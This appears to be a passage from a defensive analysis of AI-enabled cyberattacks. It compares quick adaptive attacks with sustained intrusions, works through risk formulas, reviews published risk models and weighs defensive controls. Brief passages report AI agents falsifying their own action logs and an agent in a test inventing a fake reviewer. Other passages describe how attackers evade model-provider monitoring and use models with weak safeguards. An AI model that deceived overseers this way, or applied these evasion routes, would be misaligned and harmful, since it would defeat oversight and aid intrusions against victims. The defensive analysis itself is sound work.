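The Forum suggests that experts may get less immediate value from AI tools. This is plausible for a single exploit that an expert could write anyway, but less so for a long campaign, where skilled staff are expensive and much of the work is routine. The state-sponsored operators of GTG-1002 already knew how to break into networks, and they still gave Claude most of the tactical work. A group that can already keep access to a network for years might use AI to do the same in many more networks. A test of whether AI turns a novice into a competent attacker would not detect that increase in scale.

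The emphasis on zero-days has a similar weakness. The Forum reports that nearly every company treats discovering them as a major threshold marker. But Volt Typhoon maintained its access mostly with stolen passwords. A model that was very good at managing stolen accounts but mediocre at finding new flaws could make such campaigns much cheaper without meeting the zero-day conditions. It might still meet a threshold for automated operations, but only if evaluators tested its ability to manage stolen accounts.

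### The case for simple thresholds

The companies have good reasons not to add all five properties to their thresholds. A threshold is meant to trigger a decision, often within days. The Forum acknowledges that developers already have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help. If a model also had to demonstrate persistence and deception to cross a threshold, a company that wanted to release it would have more grounds for arguing that the model had not crossed it.

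Attacks in both categories also require many of the same abilities at the start. If a model can break into a hardened network by itself, that ability already justifies restricting who may use the model, whether its users want to steal a file or stay in the network for a year.

Testing long intrusions directly would also take too long, because a company can't run a year-long test before each release. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By the end of a year-long test, attackers could probably download a model similar in ability to the one being tested.

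These are good arguments against making a threshold depend on proof of a sustained intrusion, but weaker ones against measuring persistence at all, because a useful test could be short. Testers could let an agent establish access to a range. They could then restart the machines, change the passwords and remove the footholds they find, recording after each step what the agent still controls or regains. This could take a day or two. It would measure whether the agent can keep or regain access after such changes, which The Last Ones and Zero Energy do not measure. It would not show whether the agent could stay unnoticed for months.

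A company could keep its threshold as it is and publish this result separately. A model that broke in every time but lost all access at the first password change would still cross the threshold, and defenders would know that it posed a much greater risk of theft than of long-term intrusion.

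## How the category changes a risk estimate

A defender who knows that a model is better at breaking in than at keeping access still doesn't know how much damage to expect. The usual starting point is a multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals attack 500 online shops in a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cost each victim $100,000, the expected harm is $1 million. This calculation works when every attempt has a different victim and the damage is complete once the attempt succeeds. In an adaptive attack, though, the attacker may keep trying the same victim, and in a sustained intrusion the damage depends on what happens after the break-in. Each category therefore needs its own way of estimating the success rate and the cost per victim. The numbers in the next three subsections are illustrative, except where they come from a named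 source.

### Many attempts at one result

Suppose the agent sent to steal the retailer's customer file makes 100 attempts (n = 100), each with a 2 percent chance of success (p = 0.02), and losing the file would cost the retailer $1 million. The analyst needs the chance of at least one success, because the agent can steal the file only once. Multiplying n by p would count two successes and overstate the expected harm at $2 million.

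The first attempt fails with probability 0.98. The first two both fail with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent, and all 100 fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent,

and the expected harm is about $870,000. With 10 attempts the chance would be 18 percent, and with 300 it would be over 99 percent. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring when each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing.

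The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p never changes. An agent that learns from its failures raises p as it goes. If p doubles to 4 percent after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 87 to 95 percent.

Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the retailer has no weakness this agent can exploit, and that if it does have one, each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success. The average p is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 49 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that no attempt can succeed.

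A weakness shared by many victims matters even more. If 100 retailers each have a 2 percent chance of a break-in this year, on average two of them will suffer one. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 10,000. But if all 100 run the same payment program, and the 2 percent is the chance that somebody finds a flaw in it and uses it to break into every shop, there is a 2 percent chance of 100 break-ins. The expected number is still two, so a risk estimate that gives only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

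Defenders may also interrupt the attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 1 percent chance of a permanent lockout, the thief's chance of getting the file within 100 attempts drops from 87 to 64 percent. Most published test scores come from networks that nobody was defending, so an analyst should be careful about taking p from them.

### Surviving in the network

For the agent in the power company, the break-in is only the start. Let h be the chance that defenders detect it on any given day. Assume for now that h stays constant and that defenders remove every intruder they detect. The agent survives the first day with probability 1 − h, the first two days with probability (1 − h)^2, and T days with probability

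(1 − h)^T.

| Daily chance of detection | Still there after 90 days | Still there after a year | Average days of access in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.06% | 49 |
| 1% | 40% | 2.6% | 96 |
| 0.5% | 64% | 16% | 167 |

The relevant column depends on the attacker's objective. A spy who reads a ministry's email gains something every day. If each day of access costs the ministry $10,000, the expected harm over the first year is about $490,000 with a 2 percent daily chance of detection and $965,000 with a 1 percent chance. Harm may not grow this steadily, because the spy may copy years of stored messages on the first day, and these are worth more than the messages from any later day.

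If the operator of the power company agent wants to cut the electricity after exactly a year, the expected harm is the harm from the blackout multiplied by the chance that the agent is still there. Reducing h from 2 to 1 percent roughly doubles the harm from the spy, but it makes the blackout about 40 times as likely. Small errors in h therefore change the estimate much more for access prepared for later use than for spying.

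Persistence and deception both help the intruder in this model. If half of all clean-ups miss a backdoor, a 2 percent daily chance of detection becomes a 1 percent daily chance of removal. The daily chance of removal also falls to 1 percent if technicians notice something odd on 2 percent of days but accept the intruder's false explanation half the time. Either change raises the intruder's chance of lasting 90 days from 16 to 40 percent. Deception helps less if the false messages arouse suspicion, and a defender who has found one backdoor will probably look harder for another.

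A constant h is the model's weakest assumption. Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage would correspond to a daily detection chance of about 0.6 percent. At that rate, only about one intrusion in 32,000 would last five years, as Volt Typhoon's access to some networks did. More probably, h varies widely between networks and is close to zero on equipment that nobody monitors. An analyst who applies the average to every network will underestimate how many intrusions last for years.

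### What a pooled total hides

Suppose an industry suffers 1,000 quick thefts in a year, at $100,000 each, and two sustained intrusions, at $50 million each. The thefts and the intrusions each cost $100 million in total. A report that gives only the combined $200 million omits this split, which the industry needs to decide how to spend its security budget.

The thefts affect hundreds of companies, few of which could justify hiring investigators over a loss of $100,000. Searching for hidden intruders also does little against a thief who leaves the same afternoon, so the thefts call for cheap protection that lowers p at every company. The two intrusions call for skilled people to search a small number of important networks, which raises h.

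Losses from intrusions also vary more from year to year than losses from thefts. If the thefts happen independently at an average of 1,000 a year, their total cost will almost always be between $90 million and $110 million, which companies can budget for. With an average of two intrusions a year, about one year in seven has none, and about one in seven has at least four, which cost $200 million or more. After a year with no intrusions, managers may conclude that their defences are working when they have only been lucky.

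Pooling also hides what AI has changed. The total rises to $300 million if agents double the number of thefts, or if they get better at avoiding detection and the cost of each long intrusion doubles. The right response to the first change would do little about the second.

AI companies' safety frameworks have a related problem. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), points out that these frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, while cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents. None of the 1,000 thefts would count as a large event, although together they cost as much as the two intrusions.

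### Published risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI and outside specialists, presents one of the most detailed published models. It estimates annual economic harm in nine scenarios, from an amateur's deceptive emails to a leading state's espionage. The model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. The researchers first estimate each scenario without AI, then estimate how AI would change the inputs.

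Their worked example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. These are its inputs without AI:

| Input | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of technical success | Given only for each step | 6.4% | Given only for each step |
| Average ransom paid per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
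| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The most likely values give 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The 0.064 is the probability that all nine required steps succeed. It is the product of the probabilities for each step, including getting in (60 percent), running malicious code (50 percent) and reaching other machines (65 percent).

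Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. The researchers assume that 700 criminals and groups use other people's ransomware, then multiply by a series of rough proportions to get ten groups. They estimate 150 attempts per year from what a ten-person group could manage, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often such a group might need a payment to stay motivated. They settle on 200. They then compare the implied ransom income with estimates of worldwide payments and find it plausible.

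The model suits attacks with a bounded objective, such as extortion. Murray and colleagues leave persistence out of the ransomware scenario because an attacker who finishes quickly doesn't strictly need it. That omission is reasonable, even though the incident-response company Coveware saw some form of persistence in 82 percent of ransomware attacks in 2022.

The same structure does not suit a sustained intrusion. Two of the nine scenarios involve attackers who break into an electricity company and wait for a future crisis, and one of these lists Volt Typhoon as a precedent. Yet the general formula has no term for time, and every step in it either succeeds or fails. An analyst could fix this for the electricity scenarios by adding a step that succeeds with probability (1 − h)^T. Long-term espionage would need a bigger change, because the harm per success would also have to depend on how long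 the attacker stayed.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could complete certain tasks on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. No data connect scores on these benchmarks to actual harm, so somebody has to judge the connection. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, defends relying on experts by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does so to estimate the risks of power plants.

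Nine of the 43 human experts invited made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

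Even the simulated experts' answers span a wide range. With the best AI available in late 2025, they put the annual harm from this one scenario between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with about $103 million most likely. With a model that could complete every task on both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with $196 million most likely. Each range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. The second case is no longer entirely hypothetical. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the director of the Frontier Model Forum, reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in Cybench.

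For espionage, the simulated experts estimated that current AI would reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled groups. The operators of GTG-1002, however, evidently found Claude useful. The other reason Murray and colleagues give is that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. That reflects a flaw in the method rather than an effect of AI on espionage. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

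The model also keeps defenders' behaviour fixed. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, objected that very profitable attacks would attract many more attackers, and that victims losing a lot of money would improve their defences. The commenter also asked whether the detailed model is any more accurate than asking experts to estimate the total directly. One of the researchers replied that this depends partly on how good experts are at each kind of estimate.

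Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study of worms that destroy or encrypt data. Such worms are an extreme case of an attack that exploits a weakness shared by many victims. The researchers think the main obstacle to building one is developing an "elite exploit", which spreads without any user action, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine and works on widely used software. Their survey asked experts and experienced forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months.

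Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The more detailed model, which counted only the first major worm, gave an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about some inputs, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the total than it looks, since people can reach similar totals for incompatible reasons.

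In the survey, the median expert expected AI to provide this much help by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, since the survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round.

### Ordinary attacks and rare campaigns

An article from CSIS argues that AI's urgent effect is to make ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. In the formula, this would raise the first two terms, with more attempts and a somewhat better chance of success for each. The article cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, mostly using familiar methods. It also cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on deceptive emails written by AI. The CrowdStrike figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would rise whenever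 existing attackers started using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

According to CSIS, the attackers who gain most are moderately resourced groups that can check an AI's work but used to lack the staff to operate at scale. Its most representative case is the 2025–2026 breach of nine Mexican government agencies, where one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers but personally directed every stage. Meserole adds that small water companies, hospitals and local governments may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort before, and that automation is likely to change this. If so, attempts will increase most against the victims with the highest p.

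The main reply is that a few extreme events can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 the worm WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and the worm NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. One $100 billion loss equals a million thefts of $100,000. These worms are good evidence about severe attacks in general, but not about sustained intrusions, because a worm's damage is done once it destroys the data.

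A blackout prepared months in advance would be a sustained intrusion, but its probability is much harder to estimate. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. The study finds no single technical bottleneck that AI could remove to make such an attack possible.

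If the annual chance of this blackout were one in 1,000, its expected cost would be $100 million a year, as much as the 1,000 thefts in the pooling example. At one in 100,000, it would be $1 million. Nobody has the data to tell which is closer, so the reply can't establish that rare campaigns warrant more spending than ordinary crime. It does justify estimating the risk of rare campaigns separately, with a range wide enough to reflect that uncertainty.

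Current losses are also a poor guide to the risk from access prepared for later use, because such access causes almost no losses until someone uses or discovers it. CSIS contrasts ordinary attacks with an autonomous agent using a zero-day against critical infrastructure, but a severe campaign requires neither autonomy nor a zero-day. The falling costs that help ordinary criminals could also help patient groups like Volt Typhoon, with little effect on damage figures for years.

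## Which defences work against which category

Most security advice is the same for every kind of attacker. In late 2026, CISA and its counterparts in other countries advised organisations on defending against ARTEX and similar attack frameworks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) lists CISA's main points: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching them, using phishing-resistant login, giving each account as few permissions as possible, and dividing up the network. An organisation that can afford only these measures doesn't need to know the category first, because a thief and a long-term intruder both have to get in, though the category matters more once somebody is inside.

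| Control | Effect on an adaptive attack | Effect on a sustained intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Closes a route before the attacker tries it | Blocks entry, but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside |
| Phishing-resistant login | Makes stolen passwords much less useful | The same, until the intruder steals a logged-in session |
| Limits on repeated attempts | Cuts the number of tries | Little effect on an intruder with valid credentials |
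| Network segmentation | Uses up the attacker's time | Confines the intruder |
| Automatic containment | Can stop the attack before it finishes | Closes one way in and may warn the intruder |
| Threat hunting and long log retention | Usually too late to save the data | The main way to find the intruder and its other footholds |
| Coordinated removal and rebuilding | Often more than the victim needs | Ends the intrusion if the defenders miss nothing |

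### Reducing an adaptive attacker's chances

Patching has become more urgent because systems like exploit_agent can turn a new patch into an exploit. The HACCA report cites a 2024 Verizon study in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The FBI recommends patching critical systems in "days, not months", according to the National Law Review's *FBI Cyber Officials Suggest Best Practices* (2026).

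Patching does nothing against zero-days, which are becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Defenders also have trouble telling which flaws are urgent. After the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and somebody had to check each one.

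Phishing-resistant login replaces passwords and texted codes with credentials that a fake website can't reuse. A passkey, for example, is stored on the user's device and works only with the genuine site. An agent that perfectly imitates the company's login page still gets nothing usable from an employee who falls for it.

A limit of 10 attempts instead of 100 would lower the retailer thief's chance of success from 87 to 18 percent. A limit on each address achieves little because agents can rotate the addresses they attack from, so the service also has to count failures for each account and across all accounts.

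Similar limits are useful after a break-in. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* describes an attack in which the intruder used a business application's ordinary notification function to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees. No malware was involved, so antivirus software had nothing to detect, but a cap on the number of recipients would have stopped the mass mailing.

Network segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. An engineer's laptop at the pump company needs access to the drawings but not to the backups or the payroll. An attacker on that laptop has to get past each boundary, which takes time and may set off an alert. Obstacles like these do stop some agents. According to @IT, missing permissions stopped some of the ARTEX agents' actions in victims' cloud systems, and security software on individual machines blocked some attempts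 at lateral movement.

### A six-hour attack and a next-day response

Suppose an agent breaks into a company at ten in the evening and needs six hours to copy its customer records. Security software raises an alert within a minute, but an analyst doesn't read it until eight the next morning, four hours after the agent finished and too late to save any records. If the agent copied at a steady rate, cutting the connection after an hour would have protected five-sixths of them.

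Six hours is no longer especially fast. @IT reports that attackers in one campaign that used ARTEX typically took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that a company may still need an hour to decide to take an important system offline. He recommends exposing only the services people need.

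The alternative is automatic containment, in which software isolates a machine or suspends an account without waiting for a person. A false alarm could then shut down a hospital ward's computers, and an attacker could cause false alarms deliberately to make the victim disrupt its own business. One of the AI defenders in the simulated networks described earlier locked itself out of its machine. Companies should therefore decide in advance which actions the software may take alone, starting with those that are easy to reverse, such as suspending one account for an hour, rather than those that would do much more harm if mistaken, such as disconnecting a factory.

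Automatic containment works fairly well against current agents because they are noisy. In one cloud account, an ARTEX agent performed 27 operations in 23 seconds while checking its permissions, which no human would do by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has written detection rules based on such behaviour but expects attackers to become stealthier. An agent that slows down to avoid these rules gives defenders more time, which helps much more against a thief than against an intruder who already plans to stay for a year.

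### Whether layers hold against many attempts

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines mathematically whether several imperfect defences can hold when AI makes attempts cheap and varied. Suppose each of n defences fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

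L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

With ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through. With twenty, about one in 21 million does. Doubling the number of defences therefore makes up for roughly 4,600 times as many attempts.

This strategy requires at least one defence to hold. In a second version of the model, every defence eventually fails but delays the attacker, which gives defenders time to find and remove it. If both sides become faster by the same factor, each attempt has the same chance of success, but the attacker can make more attempts. A change in their relative speed matters much more, which supports spending money on faster responses.

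Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so that a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5 percent of attempts. He calculates a less than 5 percent chance that any attacker gets through undetected.

That figure is far too low. The formula gives every attacker the average number of failed attempts, 285, but some attackers will be lucky and need far fewer. If the number varies as the model's own assumptions imply, and d is the chance of detecting each failed attempt, an attacker gets past one defence undetected with probability

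p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 51 percent.

The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets past all 15 defences is then about 99 percent. Using 22 defences, or doubling the detection rate of the original 15, would bring it below 5 percent. A modest improvement in defence therefore still offsets a very large number of attackers, which is Lohn's main conclusion, but a defender shouldn't rely on his numbers.

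The model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged findings on a message board. It assumes that defences fail independently, but one stolen administrator password can defeat several. Finally, Lohn assumes that defenders who discover an attacker can repair everything it has broken, although this repair is the hardest part of ending a sustained intrusion.

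### Removing an intruder who means to stay

In threat hunting, skilled people search for intruders without waiting for an alert. They might look for an administrator account that nobody remembers creating, or a router that contacts an unfamiliar server every night. A hunt rarely catches an intruder who steals data and leaves the same afternoon. But when an intruder has to stay for a year, even a small increase in the daily chance of detection makes a large difference, as the survival calculation in the previous section shows.

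Threat hunters need old logs to find sustained intrusions. In January 2026 the FBI published ten recommendations that include protecting security logs and keeping them for an appropriate time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Winter SHIELD*. For a backdoor like BRICKSTORM, that means well over a year. A company should keep the logs on a separate system, so that an intruder with an ordinary administrator's password can't delete them.

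Removing one foothold can fail to evict an intruder who has others. Suppose an intruder has a backdoor in a router, a spare administrator account and a stolen login, and the investigators have an 80 percent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the investigators find all three 51 percent of the time. With five footholds, they find all of them 33 percent of the time.

Acting too early makes this worse. If the defenders delete the backdoor, the intruder may notice, create new accounts and stop using the methods the defenders recognise. It may also delete logs or damage systems before leaving. Defenders who suspect a long intrusion therefore often watch quietly until they have found as much as they can, then close every known way in at once. The intruder keeps its access while they watch, so waiting a few days makes sense if it is only looking around, but very little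 sense if it is copying files or approaching the backups.

Changing passwords is not enough, because a website gives a logged-in user a token, a piece of data that keeps the session open without asking for the password again. Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* describes a tool that criminals use to trick people into granting them such tokens for Microsoft 365 accounts. The attacker can then keep access even if the account requires a second login step. Defenders therefore have to end open sessions when they replace credentials, and also replace the keys that programs use to log in to each other. As with Volt Typhoon, they should also close the route the intruder used to steal the old credentials.

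Badly compromised machines need to be rebuilt from trusted copies, with software from its original maker and only the data from backups. A backup is trustworthy only if the company made it before the break-in. If the intruder arrived in March but the oldest surviving log is from June, nobody can tell whether the April backup contains a backdoor. How long a company keeps its logs therefore also determines which backups it can use. The FBI recommends keeping backups offline and unalterable, and testing whether they can be restored.

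### Checking what people and agents claim

The same defences work against deception in both categories. One is to keep records that the suspected deceiver can't change. For example, a company that runs AI agents should send the log of their actions to a system the agents can't write to, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own records.

Another defence is out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request through a channel the requester did not supply. When a caller claims to be a nurse who has lost her phone, the help desk can ring her ward on the number in the staff directory. A video call is weaker evidence than it used to be. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon saw attackers use real-time deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. During an intrusion, defenders should also discuss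 their plans by phone or on a separate system, because the intruder may be reading their email.

A company can require a second person's approval for actions that could do great damage. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* describes how hackers used one administrator account to wipe almost 80,000 devices at Stryker in a few hours. CISA afterwards urged companies to follow Microsoft's advice, which includes requiring approval from a second administrator. That administrator has to be someone the company already knows, because in AISI's test, the agent trying to get its malicious code accepted invented an independent reviewer.

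### The HACCA report's four layers

The HACCA report groups its countermeasures into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. It presents the specific measures as illustrations and says many are theoretical or untested.

| Layer | Examples | What it mainly affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Protecting model weights from theft; giving vetted defenders the strongest cyber abilities first | Both categories, before an operation begins | Some companies restrict access already; the time gained is unknown |
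| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws or test a network's security | Adaptive attacks, by closing ways in | Good results in tests, less in slow-moving organisations |
| Detect | Decoys, shared intelligence, recognising agents by their behaviour | Sustained intrusions, and adaptive attacks if the response is fast | Early evidence for decoys; recognising agents reliably is unsolved |
| Disrupt | Cutting off computing power, money, networks or model access; inputs that make an agent malfunction | The agent and its infrastructure | Account bans work on hosted models; disabling inputs are speculative |

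Delaying the spread of capable models gives defenders time to prepare, but does nothing about an intruder already in the network. Capping how much data can leave a data centre is a relatively simple way to slow the theft of a large model's weights. The weights are so big that a cap could stretch the theft from days to months.

The defend layer has the best test results. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68 percent. Each task took about 45 minutes and cost $152. Faster repair by software makers doesn't help a hospital that needs weeks to test and install each patch, and it might even hurt the hospital by giving attackers more patches to study.

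Disrupting the agent is most useful when the agent has to survive for a long time, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from a victim's router. The most speculative measure is an input that makes a hostile agent malfunction. Researchers usually need either the model's weights or hundreds of attempts to develop such an input, and a defender may have only brief contact with the agent. The HACCA report calls this a moonshot for advanced defenders.

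### What a model provider can detect

A model provider can see requests that victims cannot. Each request in the GTG-1002 campaign looked innocent by itself, so Irregular recommends that providers look for suspicious sequences of requests. For example, an account's requests might cover more and more of one target, confirm a weakness, check whether stolen access works and then organise the data. A provider that sees this pattern can slow, flag or freeze the account. It can also reserve its most capable models for customers whose identity it has verified.

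Legitimate testers follow much the same sequence with their clients' permission, so a provider that freezes accounts too readily will obstruct defenders. The provider may also act too late. The HACCA report says Anthropic took roughly ten days to detect GTG-1002, which is far too long to stop a six-hour theft but quick for a sustained intrusion, when the provider can warn victims that somebody may still have access to their networks.

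An attacker can avoid this detection by dividing the work among several providers, none of which sees enough to recognise an intrusion. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids providers altogether. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because those models had no obvious safeguards against requests described as penetration testing.

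Attackers can also get around this defence with stolen access, because the requests come from a real customer's account. Help Net Security reported that a botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before anybody revoked them. Some victims' bills passed $100,000 in a day. Criminals resell such access cheaply, and Amazon found one campaign that used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. A sudden jump in an account's spending may reveal the theft sooner than the content of the requests does.

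### Decoys that remember an attacker

Decoys work against current agents partly because the agents try everything they find. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them for this reason. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work in October and November 2026. The HACCA report cites an experiment in which autonomous attackers directed about 90 percent of their commands at decoys.

An ordinary decoy resets after each visit. This doesn't matter if the attacker comes only once, but an intruder who returns to find last week's backdoor gone will realise that the machine is fake. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decoy that recognises returning attackers by signs such as a reused password or backdoor. Each attacker would return to its own imitation system, with its files and backdoors still in place. A database would store this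 history, and a language model would only write the replies.

The researchers have not yet built the part that gives each attacker its own history. They tested a simpler decoy in which a language model answers the commands that ordinary decoy software can't. They cut the defender's token use per session by about 63 percent, from roughly 13,100 to 4,900, by handling more commands without the model and shortening the model's instructions.

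The researchers also found that a model's output can reveal that the decoy is fake. One model produced plausible output for about 97 percent of commands in a benchmark but only 57 percent in the working decoy, partly because it printed its own reasoning on the attacker's screen. After the researchers suppressed that text, the model reached about 100 percent on a test of 13 commands. An automatic check judged plausibility, so the figure doesn't establish that the decoy would fool a person or an agent looking for signs of a fake.

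The study did not measure how much effort the decoy demands from an attacker or whether remembering attackers helps. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect wasted effort to deter opportunistic attackers, since a little extra work can make a target unattractive to them. A state that badly wants access will do the extra work, so the proposed decoy would mainly help defenders gain time and learn the intruder's methods. The intruder might still have a foothold in a real machine.

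### An incident of unknown category

On a Friday night, a technician at a hospital group gets an alert that a maintenance account is copying patient records to an outside server. Someone also created a new administrator account an hour ago. The intruder may be a thief, a gang preparing to demand a ransom, or someone who has been in the network for months.

In the first hour, the technician blocks the records server from sending data outside the hospital but keeps it available to the wards. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports the FBI's advice to preserve logs and other evidence without delaying containment, and then to revoke the intruder's credentials. The technician therefore saves the login records, then suspends the maintenance account and ends its sessions. The block has already alerted the intruder, so there is little reason to leave the new administrator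 account active. A colleague disconnects the backups in case the intruder tries to destroy them. Nobody wipes a machine yet, because it may hold the only evidence of how the intruder got in.

If the technician instead assumes the intruder is a patient spy and watches quietly over the weekend, but it is actually a thief, it will have all the records by morning. Suppose this would cost the hospital $1 million. The opposite mistake, cutting off a spy as though it were a thief, warns the spy and may add weeks to the search for its other footholds. That could be expensive, but the hospital can still do the search.

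On the first day, investigators write down provisional answers to the four questions from the decision rule. They also look for the first suspicious use of the maintenance account. A quick theft is more likely if that was on Thursday, but if it was in May, somebody has probably been using the network for months. When a software supplier emails to say that the traffic was a planned update, the investigators check by calling the supplier on the number in the contract.

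Hospitals also need outside help. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that specialists may be hard to get during a surge of attacks, so a hospital should arrange their help beforehand. The National Law Review cites an IBM finding that ransomware victims who involved the police contained the breach 16 days sooner on average. Better-prepared victims may be more likely to call the police, so this doesn't establish that calling them caused the difference.

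**The first month.** If the evidence points clearly to a theft, the hospital fixes the weakness the intruder used, replaces the affected credentials and watches for a return. If it can't rule out a sustained intrusion, it searches the whole network, closes all known footholds at the same time and rebuilds the affected machines. It searches again a few weeks later, because the intruder may try to come back once attention has moved elsewhere.

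By this stage, stopping too soon is usually the more expensive mistake. If the hospital spends $200,000 on a search and a rebuild, and the intruder was a thief who left on Friday night, most of that money is wasted. If the hospital skips the search and a spy remains, the expected loss over the next year is about $965,000, using the earlier figures for a spy with a 1 percent daily chance of detection. If the intruder is waiting to shut down the hospital's systems, the loss could be far larger. The technician should therefore act on Friday night as though the intruder is about to finish, and in the following weeks the hospital should assume the intruder is still there until there is evidence that it has left.
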